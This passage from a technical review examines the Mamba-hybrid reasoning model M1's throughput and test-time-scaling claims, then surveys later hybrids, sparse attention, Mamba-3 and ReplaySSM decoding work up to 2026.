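| 16 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| 32 | 1.43 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
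| 128 | 2.15 | 1.57 |
| 256 | 2.64 | 1.91 |
| 512 | 3.01 | 2.09 |

The threefold speedup in the abstract comes from a comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, which is not a reasoning model and does not appear in the accuracy tables. M1 is at most 2.09 times as fast as the model it matches in accuracy, and it is slower than that model when generating 32 or fewer answers at once. The team found no single model that M1 matched in accuracy while running three times as fast.

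Longer answers also increased M1's advantage. With 128 answers generated at once, lengthening them from 4,096 to 20,480 tokens raised it from 2.15 to 2.64 over Llama and from 1.57 to 1.82 over the Qwen model.

Memory use explains the Llama results well. At full length, 512 answers would need 256 GB of KV cache in Llama, but the H100 has 80 GB, so vLLM has to make some answers wait until others finish. M1 needs 55 GB for its six attention layers and about 2 GB for its Mamba states, so the whole batch fits.

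The same calculation does not explain the Qwen results. The small Qwen model also has 28 layers, but only 2 key-value heads in each, so a token adds 28,672 bytes to its cache, compared with 24,576 bytes for M1. M1 also has twice the weights to read. M1 was twice as fast, although memory traffic alone would make the two about equally fast in large batches.

Software is a likely reason. Llama has about twice the Qwen model's weights and four times its cache, so it should have been two to four times as slow if reading memory took up all the time. On vLLM it was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as slow at every batch size, which suggests that much of the Transformers' time went into something else. M1 ran on the team's own code outside vLLM. According to a footnote on that code, the team made Mamba's generation five times as fast during reinforcement learning by getting it to work with CUDA graphs, which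 let the processor replay a recorded series of operations without waiting for new instructions. Using vLLM for the Transformers was an improvement on the February test, but the factor of 2.09 still partly reflects differences in software.

### More votes in the same time

To turn speed into accuracy, the team found the batch size at which each model produced the most tokens per second. M1 reached 15,169 and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B 7,263. They then assumed that every answer was 8K (8,192) tokens long, which gives

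$$\frac{8192}{15169} \approx 0.54 \text{ s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8192}{7263} \approx 1.13 \text{ s}$$

per answer. These times are calculations from peak throughput. Nobody timed the models while they answered the AIME25 problems.

When both models vote over the same large number of answers, M1 is nearly as accurate on AIME25 as the comparison model. M1's accuracy rises about twice as fast with time, so it is more accurate for the same time budget. Using the September scores, M1 reaches 34.6 per cent after 32 answers and about 17 seconds, while the comparison model takes about 36 seconds to reach 35.0 per cent. In February, the teachers overtook the students at longer time budgets because the students' voting accuracy levelled off at a lower score. That doesn't happen here, at least up to 32 votes, but this time the comparison is with a smaller model rather than M1's own teacher.

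The conversion to seconds assumes a busy server generating hundreds of answers at once. Together they take several minutes, and the half second per answer is that time divided by the number of answers. Someone generating 32 answers to one problem on a processor they had to themselves would be using a batch size of 32, at which M1 was slower than the Qwen model. The calculation also assumes that both models' answers are equally long, but the paper doesn't report their lengths.

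A second test used the time for longer answers instead of more answers. The team generated one answer per problem at each of five length limits, the highest about 32,000 tokens. Both models improved as the limit rose, and M1 was more accurate for the same time at four of the five lengths. The same conversion is harder to defend here because batching helps least when a model generates one long answer to one question, and M1 has no measured speed advantage over the Qwen model in small batches. However, using one throughput figure for all lengths probably understates M1's advantage on the longest answers.

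### Fast generation during training

Reinforcement learning suits M1's strengths better than answering a single user's question does. The model has to write many long answers before each update, and the paper mentions typical batches of several thousand. Wang and colleagues cite DeepScaleR measurements in which generation takes more than three times as long as updating the weights. If it takes exactly three times as long, doubling generation speed shortens a training step by 37.5 per cent, and tripling it halves the step.

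The team argues that faster generation makes it practical to train on longer answers, and that longer answers produce better models. When they limited answers during GRPO to 4,096 tokens, M1 scored below 10 per cent on AIME25, compared with 23 per cent at a limit of 24,576. Part of this difference may be because the short limit made the model worse. Before any reinforcement learning, M1 already scored 22 per cent on AIME24, after training on traces up to 24,576 tokens long. A limit of 4,096 cuts off many answers before they reach a result, and training on those failures could teach the model to stop too soon.

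The experiment supports training any reasoning model, including a Transformer, on long answers. It does not show that Mamba shortens training, because the team did not train a hybrid and a Transformer side by side and compare the hours. A time saving is still plausible, since training uses large batches and long answers, the two conditions under which M1's measured lead was greatest.

### The authors' limitations and Dao's talk on hardware

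The limitations that Wang and colleagues list mostly concern speedups they had not yet made. They describe M1 as "only" three times as fast as a Transformer of its size. Its attention layers did not yet use vLLM's optimizations, and Nvidia had just released faster code for hybrid models. They say less about what M1 can do. They tested it only on maths, with one model size and one ratio of attention to Mamba, so the results don't show how a hybrid would handle programming or an argument that depends on exact recall from a long document. The First Workshop on Efficient Reasoning later selected M1 for a talk (NeurIPS, *Oral Paper Talk*, 2025).

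Dao made the broader case for such models in a talk at Harvard's Kempner Institute on 18 April 2025, four days after M1 first appeared. In the abstract, *Model Architecture Design for Modern Hardware* (2025), he argues that test-time compute has made efficient inference the driver of progress in AI, so designers should plan for it when they choose an architecture. He lists a large state, expressive update rules, and algorithms that suit the hardware as the ingredients of a strong subquadratic model.

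M1 has a small state by that standard. Its six attention layers can make up for some of the lost detail, but the paper doesn't test whether a larger state would have improved its reasoning or how much it would have slowed the model. Dao's talk also covered new forms of attention that make better use of a chip's memory and arithmetic units, and ways to combine them with state space models. More efficient attention would speed up M1's six attention layers, but a Transformer with 28 such layers would gain more.

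## May 2025 to December 2026: what later models and faster software showed

The M1 paper didn't compare its hybrid with a Transformer trained on the same reasoning data, and its one attempt to convert a reasoning model went badly. By January 2026 other companies had largely filled both gaps. Over the same period Dao's collaborators redesigned the Mamba layer for fast decoding, while other teams kept attention and made it more efficient.

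### Three later hybrids

Microsoft published the best like-for-like comparison in July 2025. Its Phi4-mini-Flash-Reasoning has 3.8 billion parameters and was a hybrid from the start, trained on 5 trillion tokens. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) sets out the design. Only one layer, in the middle of the network, stores keys and values for the whole text. The layers before it alternate Mamba with sliding-window attention, which covers only the latest 512 tokens. After it, half of the attention layers reuse the middle layer's cache. Gated memory units replace the other half and read no cache at all:

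$$y = (m \odot \sigma(W_1 x))\, W_2 .$$

Here m is the output of the last Mamba layer for the current token, and x is the input to the unit. The unit turns x into a set of gates and multiplies each number in m by its corresponding gate.

The comparison model, Phi4-mini-Reasoning, is a Transformer of the same size. Microsoft used the same body of text and the same reasoning data for both. The hybrid scored 52.3 per cent on AIME24 and the Transformer 48.1; on AIME25 the scores were 33.6 and 31.8. The Transformer had the advantage of reinforcement learning, which the hybrid had not gone through. The hybrid also used a newer variant of attention, so its lead may not be due to Mamba, but the result shows that a model can drop most of its full attention without losing accuracy in maths.

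On vLLM, the hybrid generated up to ten times as many tokens per second as the Transformer when answers were about 32,000 tokens long. The team gave the models random weights so that they would all write equally long texts. This isolates the effect of the design, but it doesn't show whether the trained hybrid needs more tokens to reach an answer.

The closest successor to M1 is a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, described in *Apriel-H1* (2025). ServiceNow distilled it from its own reasoning Transformer, using copied attention weights, reverse KL and a state size of 16, all as in M1. In early trials, reverse KL worked better than forward KL, and MOHAWK's separate stages had no clear benefit.

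The team chose which of the 50 attention layers to replace by measuring how much each one mattered. To choose the first 25, it skipped each layer in turn and recorded the drop on MMLU. It then tried swapping individual layers for Mamba, trained each trial model for 100 steps, and kept the swaps that gave the lowest loss. The number of Mamba layers rose from 25 to 27, 30, 34, 37 and 40, with more training at every stage. This worked better than replacing all the layers at once, which is what the 2025 Mamba papers had done.

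With 30 Mamba layers and extra fine-tuning, the hybrid ran more than twice as fast as its teacher and nearly matched its average score. With 40 Mamba layers, which leaves about the same share of attention layers as in M1, it ran up to 3.4 times as fast, but scores fell steadily as the number of Mamba layers rose. Both models ran on vLLM, so this is a cleaner speed test than M1's.

ServiceNow's 30-layer model needed about 56 billion tokens of distillation. Wang and colleagues had blamed their failure to distil a reasoning model on using only 10 billion. This result supports that explanation, although ServiceNow's model is also much larger and keeps more attention. The best hybrid on ServiceNow's plot of score against throughput was Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which Nvidia had trained as a hybrid from scratch on 20 trillion tokens, about 350 times as many as ServiceNow used. ServiceNow defends distillation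 as the option most teams can afford, which seems right.

Neither company tested repeated sampling. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi did, with a 7-billion-parameter model that Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon-H1R*, built by fine-tuning an existing hybrid and then applying GRPO. Every layer runs attention and Mamba side by side. They drew 512 attempts per problem with a method called DeepConf, which uses the first 16 attempts to set a confidence threshold, cuts off later attempts that fall below it, and votes over the rest. On AIME25 the results were:

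| Model | One answer | Vote | Tokens for the vote (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B (hybrid) | 83.1 | 96.7 | 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 80.0 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 75.8 | 82.8 | 175 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.0 | 86.7 | 175 |

These single-answer scores also show how far small models have come since M1, which got 23.5 per cent on the same test.

Paliotta and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a faster model could make up for being less accurate. The table doesn't test this, because Falcon-H1R was already more accurate than the three Transformers on a single answer. Chaabane and colleagues also compared the models by tokens used, not by time. In a separate speed test, Falcon-H1R generated 20 to 100 per cent more tokens per second than Qwen3-8B at larger batch sizes. Since Qwen3-8B also needed 1.9 times as many tokens, Falcon-H1R would have finished the vote roughly 2.2 to 3.7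 times as fast. At least half of the time saved comes from shorter attempts, which have more to do with training than with Mamba.

Voting did not improve accuracy on the hardest problems. On AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level questions, Falcon-H1R averaged 36.3 per cent with single answers. With voting, it scored 35.9 per cent on the 39 questions that a program could mark.

### Keeping attention and making it cheaper

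MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built a much larger hybrid. The 456-billion-parameter model in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), unrelated to Dao's M1, had one full-attention layer after every seven layers of linear attention. The company calculated that it needed a quarter of the arithmetic that DeepSeek's R1 needed to write 100,000 tokens. Its successor, M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in every layer.

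MiniMax (2025) gave its reasons in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Its earlier hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests, including MATH, but larger versions were worse at reasoning that chains several facts together. Linear attention also had less mature software, was more sensitive to rounding errors, and lacked good support for speculative decoding and for prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its work on text it has already processed. MiniMax considered these engineering problems solvable and expected efficient attention to become worthwhile as texts grew longer.

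The company later published figures for a different kind of hybrid, which mixes full attention with sliding windows. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), this hybrid and the full-attention model both score 60.3 on MATH and 86.7 on AIME 2025. On one 128,000-token test of long-context skills, the hybrid scores 72 and the full-attention model 90. The hybrid also does worse on several tests of software engineering and tool use, though better on a few others.

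Those numbers expose a weakness in the evidence for Dao's models, although they don't measure Mamba. The team tested M1 only on competition maths, where MiniMax's hybrids showed no damage, so its results may not reveal losses on other tasks. MiniMax also found that further training could hardly change the long-range attention patterns that a model forms early on, which is a problem for a team that converts a finished Transformer but not for one that trains a hybrid from scratch.

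In 2026 MiniMax moved to sparse attention, which keeps every key and value but reads only some of them. For each new token, a small index network scores all the past keys and picks the most promising blocks, and the model then computes exact attention over those blocks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a 109-billion-parameter model using this method had quality comparable to ordinary attention and decoded 7.6 times as fast at one million tokens. The company's M3 uses the method in 57 of its 60 layers, according to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026). That survey also notes that the index still has to scan every past token, so the computation it needs grows with length.

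Unlike Mamba, sparse attention keeps tokens that seem irrelevant now available for later use. But the cache still has to fit in memory, and running out of memory was a large part of Llama's problem in the M1 speed test. Gains at a million tokens are also weak evidence of gains on reasoning answers of 10,000 or 30,000 tokens.

Shrinking the cache is another option. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, which Dao co-wrote in 2025, includes a design that roughly halves the cache by having keys and values share storage.

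The most awkward result for the distilled models comes from ordinary Transformers. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) limited each token's attention to the first 4 tokens and the latest 60, without any training. The first few tokens matter because models place unneeded attention on them. With this limit, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 71.8 per cent on six general tests. Llamba, the pure Mamba student of the same model, averaged 71.5 per cent after 12 billion tokens of training, and the teacher averaged 72.5 per cent.

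With such a small window, the same Llama's score on the GSM8K maths test fell from 50.8 per cent to 2.7. A window of 512 tokens brought it back to 49.2, although Qwen2.5-7B recovered only about half of its score. The study didn't test Llamba on GSM8K or include hybrids that keep some full attention, so it doesn't refute either 2025 paper. But it suggests a control that both papers lacked. Each of M1's Mamba layers takes as much memory as 48 tokens of cache, so the team could have kept the same six attention layers and given the other 22 a short window of about that size. If that model had reasoned as well as M1 after the same training, the Mamba layers would have added little.

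### Mamba-3

In March 2026, Dao and Gu returned to the Mamba layer in *Mamba-3*, with Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026). Mamba-2 had simplified the recurrence to make training faster, which reduced quality somewhat. Paliotta and colleagues had used the older Mamba-1 in their hybrids because earlier work found that it performed better than Mamba-2 in hybrids, especially on hard reasoning. Mamba-3 is designed around the needs of decoding rather than training speed.

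The first of its three changes lets each update draw on two tokens:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t a_t\, v_{t-1}k_{t-1}^\top + \lambda_t \Delta_t\, v_t k_t^\top .$$

The model computes $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When $\lambda_t$ is 1, the middle term is zero and the formula reduces to Mamba-2's. Because the model blends neighbouring tokens this way and adds small constants to the keys and queries, it can omit a separate component that earlier Mamba layers needed.

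The second change makes the state complex-valued, so an update can rotate it as well as shrink it. To report whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, a model could rotate a stored arrow by 180 degrees at each 1 and read its direction at the end. Mamba-2 multiplies its state by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink the arrow but not turn it. On arithmetic tasks of this kind, Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3 solved them almost perfectly.

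The third change, called MIMO (multi-input, multi-output), does more computation at each step without enlarging the state. Mamba-2 adds the product of two vectors, $v_t k_t^\top$, at each step. MIMO replaces each vector with a matrix of, say, four columns, so the product can carry more information while staying the same size. This requires up to four times as much arithmetic, but decoding takes about as long because the processor can do the extra arithmetic while it waits for memory, which takes up most of each decoding step. MIMO does slow down training and prefilling, where the arithmetic units are already busy.

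At 1.5 billion parameters, the MIMO version averaged 2.2 points higher than a Transformer and 1.9 points higher than Mamba-2 on general language tests. With a state size of 64, it predicted text as well as Mamba-2 did with a state size of 128.

*Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post on Dao's site, compares its speed with that of Llama-3.2-1B on vLLM. An H100 handled 128 texts at once, with the answers as long as the prompts. The times are in seconds:

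| Tokens in prompt, and again in answer | Llama-3.2-1B | Mamba-3 | Mamba-3 with MIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.45 | 4.39 | 4.74 |
| 2,048 | 20.37 | 17.57 | 18.96 |
| 4,096 | 58.64 | 35.11 | 37.85 |
| 16,384 | 976.50 | 140.61 | 151.81 |

At 512 tokens, the length Paliotta and colleagues used, Mamba-3's speed advantage over Llama was about 1 per cent. Their much larger speedups came from using bigger batches and comparing against a Transformer that ran without a serving engine. At 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 was almost seven times as fast, partly because Llama's cache outgrew the chip's memory. For 128 texts of that length, the cache would reach about 137 GB, and the chip has 80 GB. When only prefilling was timed, Llama was faster at every length, so a user with long prompts and short answers would gain nothing from Mamba-3.

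The Mamba-3 model in this test has no attention layers, but its developers predict that linear layers will mostly be used alongside full attention, at least in language models, because attention makes up for the linear layers' weak recall. Such a hybrid would therefore get only part of the speedup in the table.

### ReplaySSM

*ReplaySSM*, which Dao's site carried in June 2026, measured how much time the parts of a hybrid model take. The code is in Johnny Liou's GitHub account, so the work is not Dao's alone. When Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super generated 256 answers at once, its state space layers took more time than any other part of the model up to 100,000 tokens, even though attention's cache grows with length. The state space layers outnumber the attention layers five to one, and engineers have spent far more effort on speeding up attention.

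Larger states are another reason. M1 stored 16 numbers per channel, whereas 64 or 128 is now typical, and Falcon-H1R uses 256. If M1 had used 128, its states would have taken 35 MB per answer instead of 4.3 MB. A Mamba layer reads its whole state and writes it back at every token, so the larger states would have caused as much memory traffic per token as reading about 2,800 tokens of cache in M1's six attention layers. M1's small states limited its memory but also made this traffic easy to overlook.

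ReplaySSM avoids most of the writing. It leaves an old state $S_0$ in memory and keeps the inputs since then, the pairs $v_j$ and $k_j$, in a short buffer. The layer can then compute its output without building the new state:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j^\top q_t)\, w_j v_j + c\, S_0 q_t .$$

$w_j$ and $c$ account for how far each input and the old state have faded. Each $k_j^\top q_t$ is a single number, so the sum takes little compute. When the buffer is full, after 8 tokens in Nemotron-3, the layer folds the buffer's contents into the state and starts again. The output is the same as before, apart from rounding.

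For a state of 128 × 128 four-byte numbers, an ordinary step moves about 132 KB. A buffer of 8 reduces the average to about 77 KB, a factor of 1.7. In measurements on the Nemotron-3 models, this operation ran 1.43 to 1.84 times as fast. Whole models sped up less because the rest of the network is unchanged, with the large ones running up to 1.43 times as fast.

The bigger gain is in speculative decoding, where a model checks several guessed tokens at once. vLLM saved a full copy of the state for every guess so it could undo the wrong ones. With many users at once, this made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. The method from *The Mamba in the Llama* avoided the copies but still wrote one state at each step, and it had been tested on only one answer at a time. With ReplaySSM, the server undoes a wrong guess by dropping it from the buffer. At the largest batch sizes, speculative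 decoding with ReplaySSM was 1.87 to 1.96 times as fast as ordinary decoding on vLLM.

That test used GSM8K prompts and always took the most likely next token. Repeated sampling picks tokens at random, which usually makes them harder to predict, so the gain there would probably be smaller. The figures also compare hybrids with themselves, not with Transformers. Speculative decoding already sped up Transformers dependably, so ReplaySSM partly removes a disadvantage that the 2025 speed tests didn't measure.

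### Adoption

Hybrids are now common among leading open models. In June 2026 Dao listed Nvidia's Nemotron-3, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear as examples, though he still called Transformers the industry standard. Nemotron-3 uses Mamba-2. Qwen3.5 has three linear layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, for each attention layer. Gated DeltaNet can erase an old entry from the state before writing a new one, while Mamba-2 can only let old entries fade. Large developers have not settled on one design, and MiniMax's M3, for example, uses sparse attention.

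Dao's case for fast decoding has also broadened since his Harvard talk. The 2026 posts on his site still mention long reasoning and reinforcement learning, but they add AI agents, which call tools and reason again after each result. A fixed-size state suits agents because their context grows as they work, but they may also need to recall an exact line from much earlier, which attention does better.
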